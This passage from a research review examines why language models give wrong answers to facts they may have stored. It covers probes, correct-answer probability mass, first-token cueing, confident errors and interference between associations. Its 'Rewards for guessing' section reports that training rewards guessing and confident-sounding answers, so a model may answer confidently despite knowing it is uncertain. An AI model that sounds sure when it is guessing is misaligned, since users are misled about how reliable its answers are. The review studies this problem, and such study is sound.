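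Gekhman and colleagues do not report such a test, but their design reduces the problem. Most of the wrong candidates were answers the model itself had produced, so they were usually plausible. The probe also could not have relied on how likely the model was to give an answer. In training, the correct answer was the greedy one and the wrong answer was usually less likely, so a probe that used likelihood would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom.

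A probe might also take a shortcut by detecting how easy the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then tried to predict the same model's success from other models' hidden states. If a model's states contain private information about what it knows, they should predict its success better than another model's states do.

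On the full test sets, a model's own states were not consistently better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so information about one model's success also helped to predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, but not in mathematics.

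The advantage on factual questions was small. In a comparison that also included a larger Qwen model, Gemma's own states beat the best alternative by 0.034 on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 against 0.50, so even Gemma's own states were barely better than chance on these questions. The comparison may also favour a model's own states, because when the two models disagree, any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction.

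Much of what these probes detected was probably familiarity with the people and things in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual tests.

These findings weaken claims that a model has special access to whether it will be right. They are less of a problem for Inside-Out, because knowing a question is easy does not help a probe rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". A more direct test would use Llama's hidden states to rank Gemma's candidate answers. If they worked as well as Gemma's own hidden states, the probe's success would be weak evidence about what Gemma in particular knows.

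Strong rival answers may be especially hard to distinguish from correct ones with probes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided errors into those caused by a strong but misleading association with the subject and those with little connection to it. Hidden states for the first group overlapped with those for correct answers. In Llama, methods that use hidden states to detect errors had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on this group.

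Orgad and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained probes to identify types of error. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept repeating one wrong answer. Both results suggest that probes partly measure how strongly a model connects an answer with a question, whether or not the answer is true. If so, probes would be least reliable on the errors that interference should produce. The B58 example shows that a probe can sometimes rank the right answer above a strong rival, but not how often.

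A probe's accuracy also depends on how statements are worded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order or translated them. They trained new probes on each altered set so the probes could adapt. Before these changes, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but they became less accurate as the model assigned the statements lower probability.

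Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as an average over all phrasings of a question, but they tested only one phrasing of each. The probe's score might well fall with more phrasings, but the gap might not shrink, because Haller and colleagues found that P(True) got worse faster than the probes did.

### Why a readable answer may not affect the output

Even if a probe detects the right answer, the model may not be using that information. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The later layers use the first, which favours BMW, and ignore the second, which is high when the correct answer is Volvo. A probe trained on enough examples would learn to use the second number and would choose Volvo. Setting that number to zero would ruin the probe's prediction, but the model would still answer BMW.

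Hidden states contain a lot of information that the current answer does not need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, notes that some of it may be left over from earlier processing. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked models that process both images and text whether a particular object was in a picture. Probes could read the colours and materials of the background objects from the hidden states, which the question did not ask about.

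To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with a vision model that counts objects. Probes could read the count from the last layer's states for the objects, but replacing those states did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states changed the answer, even though probes could read little about the count there.

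Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They divided the hidden states into thousands of features and ranked the features both by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

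The model used some of what the probe detected, but much of the probe's signal had little effect on the model's answers. In one test of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", without making the model more accurate. These features therefore did not simply carry the correct answer. The model had been told to answer wrongly, so the figures may differ for ordinary recall.

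Inside-Out's probe is also limited because it tests recognition rather than recall. It reads the hidden state after the candidate answer is already in the text. A model that has just processed "Volvo Buses" may be able to connect that name with the B58, even if the question alone would never have led the model to it. P(True) also includes the candidate, so comparing it with the probe is fair, but neither method shows whether "Volvo Buses" was available when the model answered "BMW".

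To show that, researchers would need to find a representation of the right answer before the model starts to reply, strengthen it, and see whether the model then gives that answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did something similar with a simpler kind of information. They found patterns in the hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as a person or film. By changing these patterns, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it did not. However, the patterns indicate only whether an entity is familiar, not which answer about it is correct.

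## Where the correct answer sits in the output, and why errors can be confident

Output probabilities show which answers were available to a model more directly than a probe does, because the decoding rule uses them to choose the answer. If the correct answer's probability was only slightly below the rival's, the model came close to giving the correct answer. Estimates of how often this happens depend on how researchers treat answers with several names and what they count as an error.

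### Rank, probability and correct-answer mass

A token's rank is its position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable, so greedy decoding always picks the token of rank 1. A token of rank 2 might have a probability of 0.49 or 0.0001, depending on the probability of the top token. Rank sets only an upper limit on probability, which is $1/k$ for a token of rank $k$, because at least $k-1$ other tokens are as probable or more so. At rank 1,000 the limit is 0.001.

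Neither number is enough when an answer can begin in several ways. Correct-answer mass adds up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin the correct answer:

$$M = \sum_{v \in S} p(v)$$

Here $S$ is the set of those first tokens and $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Yeom and colleagues build $S$ from each question's accepted answers, usually 5 to 20 names. They vary each name's capitalization and leading space and keep the first token of every version, which leaves 12 to 20 different tokens.

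In one example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Among the tokens that can begin this answer, the model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. These add up to 0.490, and the reported total is 0.501, presumably because rarer spellings add a little. Greedy decoding instead picks "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because it is the most probable single token at 0.312, even though the correct answer has more probability in total.

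The model fails here because it splits its probability between spellings, and it would have answered correctly if it had put the whole 0.501 on "Saint". Split spellings may therefore cause recall failure even without a strong competing answer.

Correct-answer mass is an upper limit on the chance of a correct answer, not an estimate of it, because the same tokens can also begin wrong answers. For example, "St" could begin "St Petersburg", and "C" could begin many other answers.

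### How often errors leave probability on the correct answer

Yeom and colleagues measured correct-answer mass in nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. The researchers counted the errors in which the correct answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2.

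These made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows six of the nine models. A wrong answer is a same-start error if its first token could have begun the correct answer, and a different-start error otherwise.

| Model | Errors in 3,000 questions | Errors with mass of at least 0.2 | Of all errors: same start | Of all errors: different start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
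| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 14% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 35% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 12% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 24% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 37% | 10.2% |

The cutoff of 0.2 is arbitrary, and the percentages depend on it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the percentage falls from 54% at a cutoff of 0.1 to 37% at 0.4. For the smallest Qwen model, it falls from 28% to 6.5% over the same range. Larger models have higher percentages at every cutoff.

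Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often fail to give answers they know. Part of the increase is expected, since larger models make fewer errors overall and there are fewer questions they know nothing about. But the number of these errors also rose, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest.

### When the rival starts with the same token

About 80% of the errors with substantial correct-answer mass are same-start errors, which are weak evidence that the correct answer was available. If the correct answer is "Adam Smith" and the model answers "Adam Levine", the token "Adam" counts towards the correct answer even if the model would almost always follow it with "Levine". If "Adam" has a probability of 0.9 and "Smith" a probability of 0.01 after it, the correct-answer mass is 0.9, but the chance of the answer "Adam Smith" is only 0.009. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge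 that their measure cannot distinguish this case from one in which "Smith" was a likely continuation.

Common words cause a similar problem. The two smallest Qwen models often began their replies with "The". If any accepted answer begins with "The", as many titles do, all of that token's probability counts as correct-answer mass, whatever the model would write next.

Some same-start errors may be correct answers. Yeom and colleagues marked answers by matching text against a list of accepted names, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as wrong. In Llama 3.1 70B, 83% of the same-start errors matched an accepted name for at least the first two tokens. The paper's example of a same-start error is "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington", but text matching would normally accept that reply because it contains the correct name. Many of the real cases are probably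 shortened or reworded versions of the correct answer.

Sok and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's score depended heavily on how its answers were marked. Averaged over three sets of questions, it scored 49% when an answer had to match an accepted name exactly, but 66% when another language model judged the answer's meaning. The same model scored only 45% in a test by Yeom and colleagues, although their marking was probably less strict than an exact match.

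Errors in which the wrong answer starts with a different token from the correct one are better evidence. If a model begins "Moscow" when the answer is Saint Petersburg, the probability of "Moscow" isn't counted toward the correct answer. These cases make up 3% to 10% of all errors. The true share of errors in which the correct answer was a serious competitor could be lower, because some of the probability counted toward it could belong to another wrong answer, such as Saint Helena. It could also be higher, because the cutoff leaves out errors where the correct answer had a probability of, say, 0.15.

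In most different-start errors, unlike the St Basil's example, the wrong first token had a higher probability than all the correct spellings together. This was true in all nine instruction-tuned models, where the median ratio of the wrong token's probability to the correct spellings' combined probability was between 1.13 and 1.65, compared with 0.62 for St Basil's. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single spelling had at least 95% of the correct answer's total probability in 82% of the cases. So in large instruction-tuned models, the correct answer is mostly less probable than a single wrong token, which is the pattern that interference would produce. Adding up the probabilities of the correct spellings before choosing an answer would rarely help.

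This also weakens the paper's claim that errors differ from correct answers mainly in how widely the correct answer's probability is spread. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in different-start errors and 0.78 in correct answers with a mass of at least 0.2. But the paper's appendix shows that the total mass differed just as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79, so the errors had less probability on the correct answer to begin with. Some gap was also inevitable, because a correct token that loses to another token cannot have a probability above 0.5.

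Yeom and colleagues also tested longer answers, but they report the results inconsistently. They asked the same Qwen model to reply in full sentences and measured the correct-answer mass at the point where the answer appears. For wrong replies, they give an average of 0.77 in the main text but describe the mass as close to zero in the appendix.

### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues tested more directly whether a model could have given the correct answer. In their method, first-token cueing, they put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue with greedy decoding. If the correct answer is Paris and its first token is "P", the model has to produce the rest of the name itself.

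They tested this on 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The main results cover about 12,000 English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, because otherwise the first token would be the whole answer. The single token corrected 22% to 49% of errors. The three weakest models had the lowest figures, and all the others were above 40%.

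Cueing also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, ranging from 4% in Llama 3.1 70B to 37% in the smallest Gemma model. Still, every model gained far more correct answers than it lost.

The effect depended on the rank of the correct first token before the researchers supplied it. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Share of all errors | Errors corrected by cueing |
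|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

When the correct token already had rank 1, supplying it made no real difference, because the model would have started with it anyway. Only 7.4% of errors were of this kind, whereas Yeom and colleagues found 12% to 37% same-start errors. The figures are not directly comparable, because Sok and colleagues looked at only one spelling of each answer. But strict marking would also produce this gap if it had turned many correct answers into same-start errors.

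Cueing worked best when the correct token was near the top of the list, but it also corrected many errors where the token was far down. Multiplying the two columns suggests that roughly a third of all corrections involved a token ranked below 50.

### How much the token gives away

Several results suggest that the first token also gives the answer away to some extent. Longer first tokens helped more than shorter ones, although even a single character helped. Cueing also helped less in Russian than in English, probably because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter.

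Sok and colleagues first tested whether the token had to be correct. A random token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference in the one model they tested. Starting the reply therefore does not help by itself, but a correct token would do better than all of these alternatives even if it worked only as a hint.

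The paper's main control compares a correct first token with an equally likely wrong one, such as "P" and "L" for an Olympic host city. It pairs questions and swaps the tokens, so that each token is correct for one question and wrong for the other. The swap matters because some tokens nearly always lead to the same ending, as "Leon" does to "Leonardo", so the model would look confident after them whatever the question.

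The correct and wrong tokens changed the model's original answer about equally often. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct token changed 74% of answers and the wrong one changed 78%. A changed answer therefore does not show that the model recognised the correct start. However, the continuation was more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of questions. These figures would imply that models recognised the correct start in about 20% to 33% of questions, if they were equally likely to be more confident after either token in the rest.

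The evidence is stronger for the questions where cueing led to a correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25% of questions correctly when the researchers used the more confident of its two continuations, and 30% when they always used the correct token. Since the wrong token almost never led to a correct answer, the model must have been more confident in the correct continuation for about five out of six of the questions it could answer from the correct token. It had already answered some of these correctly under another name, so the figure for errors alone may be lower.

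The control rules out a guess based only on the type of answer, but not one based on a loose association. Paris has hosted the Olympics three times, so a model that links Paris with the Olympics in general could continue confidently from "P" without having stored that Paris hosted the 1900 games.

A separate check compared cueing with the 16-attempt test, in which two Llama models reasoned through each question without a cue and needed only one correct answer. Cueing corrected about 60% of the errors that reasoning also corrected at least once, but only 27% to 34% of the others. Most of the errors that cueing corrected were therefore on questions the models could answer without being given any part of the answer. The rest may be good guesses, or facts the models knew but failed to recall in 16 attempts.

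The models could rarely find the start of the correct answer unaided. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B completed an answer from each letter A to Z and each digit 0 to 9. The 36 answers included a correct one for 64% of questions, but choosing the most probable of them raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. When the original answer began with the wrong character, the model continued more confidently from the correct character than from the median alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than from its own original choice in only 40%.

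### What a low rank shows

If the correct answer has a low rank, greedy decoding will not produce it and sampling seldom will. A low rank also limits how much of the error a single rival can explain. If the correct token has rank 1,000 and the rival is removed, another wrong token would take its place, as "Melbourne" did when "Sydney" was deleted from model B.

In about 71% of the errors that Sok and colleagues studied, the correct first token ranked sixth or lower, so its probability was at most about 0.17. Some of these answers may have had another spelling whose first token was more probable. Even so, most errors were probably not close contests between the correct answer and one rival.

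But a low rank does not show that the fact is missing. Cueing corrected 30% of the errors where the correct token ranked below 1,000, and Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a probe ranked first although the model never produced them in 1,000 samples. A competing association in an earlier layer may cause the low rank.

### Why competition alone does not explain confidence

Models are usually somewhat uncertain when they answer wrongly. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, a more spread-out distribution over first tokens predicted a wrong answer, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83. This fits the simplest picture of competition, in which the two answers share the probability, for example 0.40 for the rival and 0.30 for the correct answer. But some wrong answers have a probability above 0.9, and competition alone does not explain those.

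One possible explanation is that training sharpens the probabilities. Sharpening raises each probability to a power and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_j p_j^k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, $q_i$ is the new one, and $k$ is a number above 1. In the following example, $k$ is 3, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of one third. The remaining 0.30 is spread over 30 other tokens.

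| Token | Original probability | Cubed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.703 |
| Correct answer | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.297 |
| 30 others at 0.01 each | 0.30 | 0.00003 in total | 0.0003 in total |

Sharpening raises the competing answer's probability from 0.40 to about 0.70, while the correct answer stays at about 0.30. Nearly all of the increase comes from the unlikely tokens. Because sharpening never changes the order of the tokens, it cannot cause an error under greedy decoding, but it can make an existing error look confident.

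A very confident error requires either strong sharpening or a rival that was well ahead before sharpening. For example, turning a lead of 0.40 over 0.30 into a probability of 0.95 would require a $k$ of about 10.

### How instruction tuning changes the probabilities

Yeom and colleagues argue that instruction tuning has this sharpening effect and that the effect grows with model size. In different-start errors, base models gave the wrong first token an average probability of about 0.3 at every size. In instruction-tuned models, that average rose from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama.

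The comparison between instruction-tuned and base models is most reliable for the two largest pairs, which have more than 100 errors of this kind per model. In both pairs, the wrong token had a higher average probability in the instruction-tuned model. It averaged 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 72B and 0.31 in its base version, and 0.49 and 0.33 in the corresponding Llama 70B models. Small Qwen base models often begin with a line break instead of an answer, and some had fewer than 20 of these errors. The largest Qwen model also differs from the smaller ones in more than size, because it comes from an older generation.

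Instruction tuning had a much smaller effect on how often errors left substantial probability on the correct answer. The share of such errors was 42% in the base version of Qwen 72B and 41% in the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 70B, it was 40% and 47%. This fits the idea that instruction tuning mostly makes existing errors more confident, but doesn't prove it, because each model made errors on different questions. A better test would follow the same wrong answer from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

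These results also don't cover the most confident errors. A case is included only if the correct answer has a probability mass of at least 0.2, so a wrong token in this group cannot have a probability above 0.8.

### Confident errors about known facts

Simhi and colleagues looked for cases where a model knew the answer but confidently gave a wrong one. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and a larger Gemma base model. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

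They began with questions that a model answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, when given three worked examples. They then put one of two short texts before each question and included only one worked example. In one text, a child asks for help with a school project. The other introduces two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a difficult test. It says Alice is smarter and tells the model that Bob only needs to pass, that half marks are enough, and that guessing is better than leaving a blank. It also contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

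For most models, this produced more than 1,000 errors from up to 20,000 questions. The researchers also removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been correct answers in another form, so their marking was more careful than a simple text match.

One study measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and how far repeated samples agreed in meaning. For each measure, it used the cutoff that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cutoff, so a confidence filter would have let them through.

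Instruction-tuned models were more confident than base models when they were wrong. With the child's text, about 20% of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This agrees with the contrast Yeom and colleagues found between base and instruction-tuned models, and it extends to errors where the correct answer has at most a tenth of the probability.

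The confident errors also tended to occur on the same questions. Of the questions that the model answered with a confident error under either text, 18% to 36% had one under both, depending on the model and dataset. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was only 3% to 13%. This suggests that something about the question itself makes a confident error likely, and a strong competing answer is one possible cause. The overlap doesn't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer both times, because it only counts questions.

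Sharpening could explain how a model can answer correctly six times and then be confidently wrong. Suppose the correct answer leads the rival by 0.60 to 0.40. Cubing both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.77 to 0.23, so the model looks fairly sure of the right answer. If a change in the setting reverses the original odds, the correct answer's probability falls from 0.77 to 0.23 after sharpening, compared with a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 without it, and the model looks fairly sure of the rival.

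The 10% to 40% range does not show how common confident errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce errors. The text about Alice and Bob may lead a model to imitate a weak student and so give a wrong answer without any failure of recall. The child's text has no such instruction, so its results are easier to interpret. Simhi and colleagues call the changes seemingly trivial and say they could happen in real use, which is fair for the child's request but less so for the Alice and Bob text.

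### Rewards for guessing

Confident errors may also arise because training teaches models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who answer every exam question because a blank scores zero. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore averages 0.25 points when it guesses and 0 when it answers "I don't know".

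If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess with a 25% chance of being right would score 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average. In general, if a wrong answer loses $c$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to stop penalising uncertain answers.

Many developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can earn better ratings by sounding sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, a model may have information about its own uncertainty and still answer confidently.

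Guessing and sharpening are compatible explanations, because a reward for correct answers also favours sharper probabilities. Suppose that the probabilities in the earlier example (0.40, 0.30 and thirty values of 0.01) are the real chances that each answer is correct. A model that sampled its answers in those proportions would be right about 25% of the time (0.40² + 0.30² + 30 × 0.01²), while one that always gave the leading answer would be right 40% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes probability towards the leading answer, even when that answer is wrong.

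The incentive to guess explains why a model answers at all, and perhaps why it sounds confident, but not why a model that has stored a fact would give a different answer, since the correct one would score higher. Interference would have to explain why the model chooses the wrong answer, possibly along with how well known that answer is.

Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such large differences between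 leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them.

The rates do not separate ignorance from recall failure, because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model never learned the fact or stored it but gave a rival answer. To separate the two, testers would have to give each model an easier test of the same facts, as Calderon and colleagues did with the original Wikipedia passages.

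## What interference between associations is and how it could arise in a network

Interference, unlike guessing, might explain why a model gives a competing answer when it has stored the right one. The idea comes from research on human memory, which offers useful distinctions but cannot show that language models fail for the same reasons as people.

### Interference in human memory

In the 1890s the psychologist John Bergström asked people to sort 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. They then sorted the shuffled deck again, with the piles in different places. MacLeod recounts in *Interference theory* that the second sort took much longer and that people often slipped back into the old arrangement. When the second deck had different words or pictures, there was almost no delay, so tiredness was not the cause. Bergström concluded that the old associations had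 survived and were interfering with the new ones.

In 1932 John McGeoch argued that people forget because of what they do between learning something and trying to recall it, and because conditions have changed by then. Psychologists had long assumed that memories simply fade, but he argued that time alone does not explain forgetting. This work led to the theory of response competition, in which several responses become associated with the same cue and the person gives the strongest one, though the others may still be in memory.

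Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone showed in 1966 that people can hold memories they fail to recall. Their participants studied lists of words from various categories, and those who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than those who did not. Tulving and Pearlstone described the extra words as available in memory but not accessible without a cue. Likewise, a fact that a model has encoded but fails to recall is available but not accessible.

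Competition between associations can slow recognition without producing a wrong answer. In 1974 John Anderson described the fan effect, using sentences that placed people in locations, such as a hippie in a park. The more sentences participants had learned about a person or place, the longer they took to recognise any one of those sentences.

Interference also depends on the type of test. In experiments from 1914 that MacLeod describes, Rosa Heine found that later learning made earlier material harder to recall but not harder to recognise. Language models also tend to recognise more than they recall, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause, because recognition is easier than recall for many reasons.

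Psychologists still disagree about how much of human forgetting is due to interference. MacLeod says it is probably the main cause, whereas Wixted (2004) calls the older textbook account based on interference "ultimately incorrect". Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) questioned whether competition between stronger and weaker memories explains why recalling some items makes others harder to recall.

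MacLeod also separates interference from inhibition, in which competition weakens the target memory. The same distinction applies to a language model, where a rival answer might only score higher than the correct one, or might also lower the correct answer's score.

### A definition for language models

For a language model, interference involves associations that training has stored in its weights, another name for its parameters. It occurs on a particular question when three conditions hold:

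- The model encodes the fact.
- The model gives a rival answer to the question.
- The model would have given the correct answer if the association behind the rival had been weaker and everything else had stayed the same.

The third condition distinguishes interference from other recall failures. The table shows five other causes of a wrong answer, using the capital of Australia as an example.

| Cause | What happened | Observation that would point to it |
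|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model never learned that Canberra is the capital | It fails every favourable test, and weakening "Sydney" brings out another wrong answer |
| Learned falsehood | The model learned that Sydney is the capital | It states the falsehood in many wordings, even when the original passage leads up to "Canberra" |
| Overwriting during training | Later training erased the link to Canberra | An earlier saved copy of the model passes the favourable tests, but the final one fails them |
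| Competition in the prompt | The prompt names Sydney as the capital | The error disappears when the statement is removed |
| Split spellings | The correct answer's probability is divided among several first tokens | Together, the correct tokens have more probability than the wrong one |

A learned falsehood can be hard to separate from interference. In a typical case of interference, the competing answer comes from a true and useful association, such as Sydney being Australia's largest city or BMW making a B58. But a model trained on both true and false statements about Australia's capital may store both. The false association could then interfere with the true one, and the error would be both a learned falsehood and a case of interference.

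Bergström concluded that the old associations had survived, and their survival distinguishes interference from overwriting. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) also distinguishes overwriting, which researchers usually call catastrophic forgetting, from competition among items in a prompt. Overwriting changes the weights, and if it erases a fact completely, rewording the question cannot bring the fact back.

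### How a network could hold a fact and still get it wrong

A linear associative memory is a very simple network that shows how interference could arise. It stores each fact as two vectors, or lists of numbers: a key that represents the question and a value that represents the answer. It combines all the facts in a single matrix:

$$W = \sum_i w_i\, v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of fact $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight for how strongly the network has learned it. To answer a question with vector $q$, the network multiplies $W$ by $q$ and compares the result with each value. If the values are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the score for answer $j$ is:

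$$s_j = v_j^{\top} W q = w_j\,(k_j^{\top} q)$$

The term $k_j^{\top} q$ measures the overlap between the stored key and the question. If both have length 1, the overlap is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. An answer's score is its weight multiplied by this overlap.

Suppose the network has learned that Volvo makes the B58 bus with a weight of 1, and that BMW makes the B58 engine with a weight of 4. A question about the bus matches the bus's key perfectly, so Volvo scores 1 × 1 = 1.0. The engine's key overlaps with the question by 0.3, because both involve the name "B58", so BMW scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the network answers BMW.

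The fact about the bus is still intact. Removing the BMW fact from $W$ leaves Volvo's score at 1.0 and Volvo wins, which meets the third condition for interference. Volvo also wins if the overlap is 0.2, because BMW then scores 0.8. With these weights, BMW wins whenever the overlap is above 0.25.

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. These depend on the scale of the scores, so the table shows them for the original scores and for scores ten times as large, with Volvo and BMW as the only candidates.

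| Overlap of the engine's key | Volvo's score | BMW's score | Volvo's probability | Volvo's probability with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% | 88% |

Multiplying the scores by ten sharpens the probabilities, so a small change in overlap turns a confident correct answer into a confident error.

A question can also match the right fact less closely and still be more likely to get the right answer. Suppose a rewording describes the bus without its model number, and the overlap falls to 0.5 for the bus and 0.05 for the engine. Volvo then scores 0.5 and BMW scores 0.2, so the network answers Volvo.

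Instead of one strong association, the rival may have many facts that share the value "BMW", whose contributions add up. Twelve BMW facts, each with a weight of 1 and an overlap of 0.1, would also give BMW a score of 1.2. Removing any one of them would lower BMW's score only to 1.1, which would still be the highest score.

If the values are not at right angles, the rival can also lower the correct answer's score. Suppose the values for Volvo and BMW point partly in opposite directions, with an overlap of −0.2. In the first example, Volvo's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.76 and BMW's from 1.2 to 1.0. Removing the BMW fact from the matrix would restore Volvo's score to 1.0, but deleting the word "BMW" from the list of possible answers would leave it at 0.76.

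This memory can also fail without a competing association. Each stored pair maps a key to a value, and the matrix has no mapping from the value back to the key. A reversed question would therefore fail even if the network had learned only one fact, which resembles the reversal curse.

### Why a trained network might avoid this

Interference in the linear memory requires a large overlap between questions, which is unlikely to occur by chance. In a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.016. A rival with a weight of 4 would gain about 0.06 from that overlap, far too little to beat a score of 1.0. An overlap of 0.3 would mean the model represents the two questions as similar, perhaps because they share a name.

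The example also adds facts to the matrix without correcting errors, whereas a language model's training adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is poor. If no key is a combination of the others, some matrix will return exactly the right value for every key, even when the keys overlap. Enough training on both B58 facts could therefore remove the interference. Interference would be more likely to remain for facts the model has seen only a few times, or for wordings that are rare in training.

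Real networks also contain nonlinear steps that can filter out weak matches. Suppose the network subtracts 0.35 from each overlap and sets any negative result to zero. In the first example, the engine's overlap of 0.3 would become 0, while the bus's would become 0.65, so the answer would be Volvo. The linear memory therefore shows that interference is possible, but not that it is common in language models.

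### Contributions that add up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Both add their outputs to the hidden state, so the final logits are roughly the sum of many contributions.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how these contributions combine in Pythia 2.8B, an open model. Given a prompt asking which country the Colosseum is in, some heads responded mainly to the subject, "Colosseum", and raised the scores of related words such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others responded mainly to the relation, here the request for a country, and raised the scores of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". A third type of head did both, and the MLPs also raised the scores of many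 countries. "Italy" scored highest because it received support from both the subject and the relation.

The heads that respond to a subject can also raise the scores of answers to a different question. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raised the score of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire", and that this explains why wrong answers related to the subject often rank highly.

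Interference could plausibly arise this way. For example, "Australia" might add 3 to the logit for Sydney and 1.5 to the logit for Canberra, while "capital" adds 1 to Canberra and nothing to Sydney. Sydney would then have the higher total, 3 to 2.5, even though the model has linked Canberra to both parts of the question. Chughtai and colleagues included only prompts where the correct answer was among the ten most probable tokens, and it was usually first. They explain how the model produces correct answers, but they did not test whether the same process causes errors.

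They also cite 2021 work in which Mor Geva and colleagues interpret MLPs as memories made of keys and values. That interpretation makes the linear memory a reasonable starting point, although a real MLP has a nonlinear step between its keys and values.

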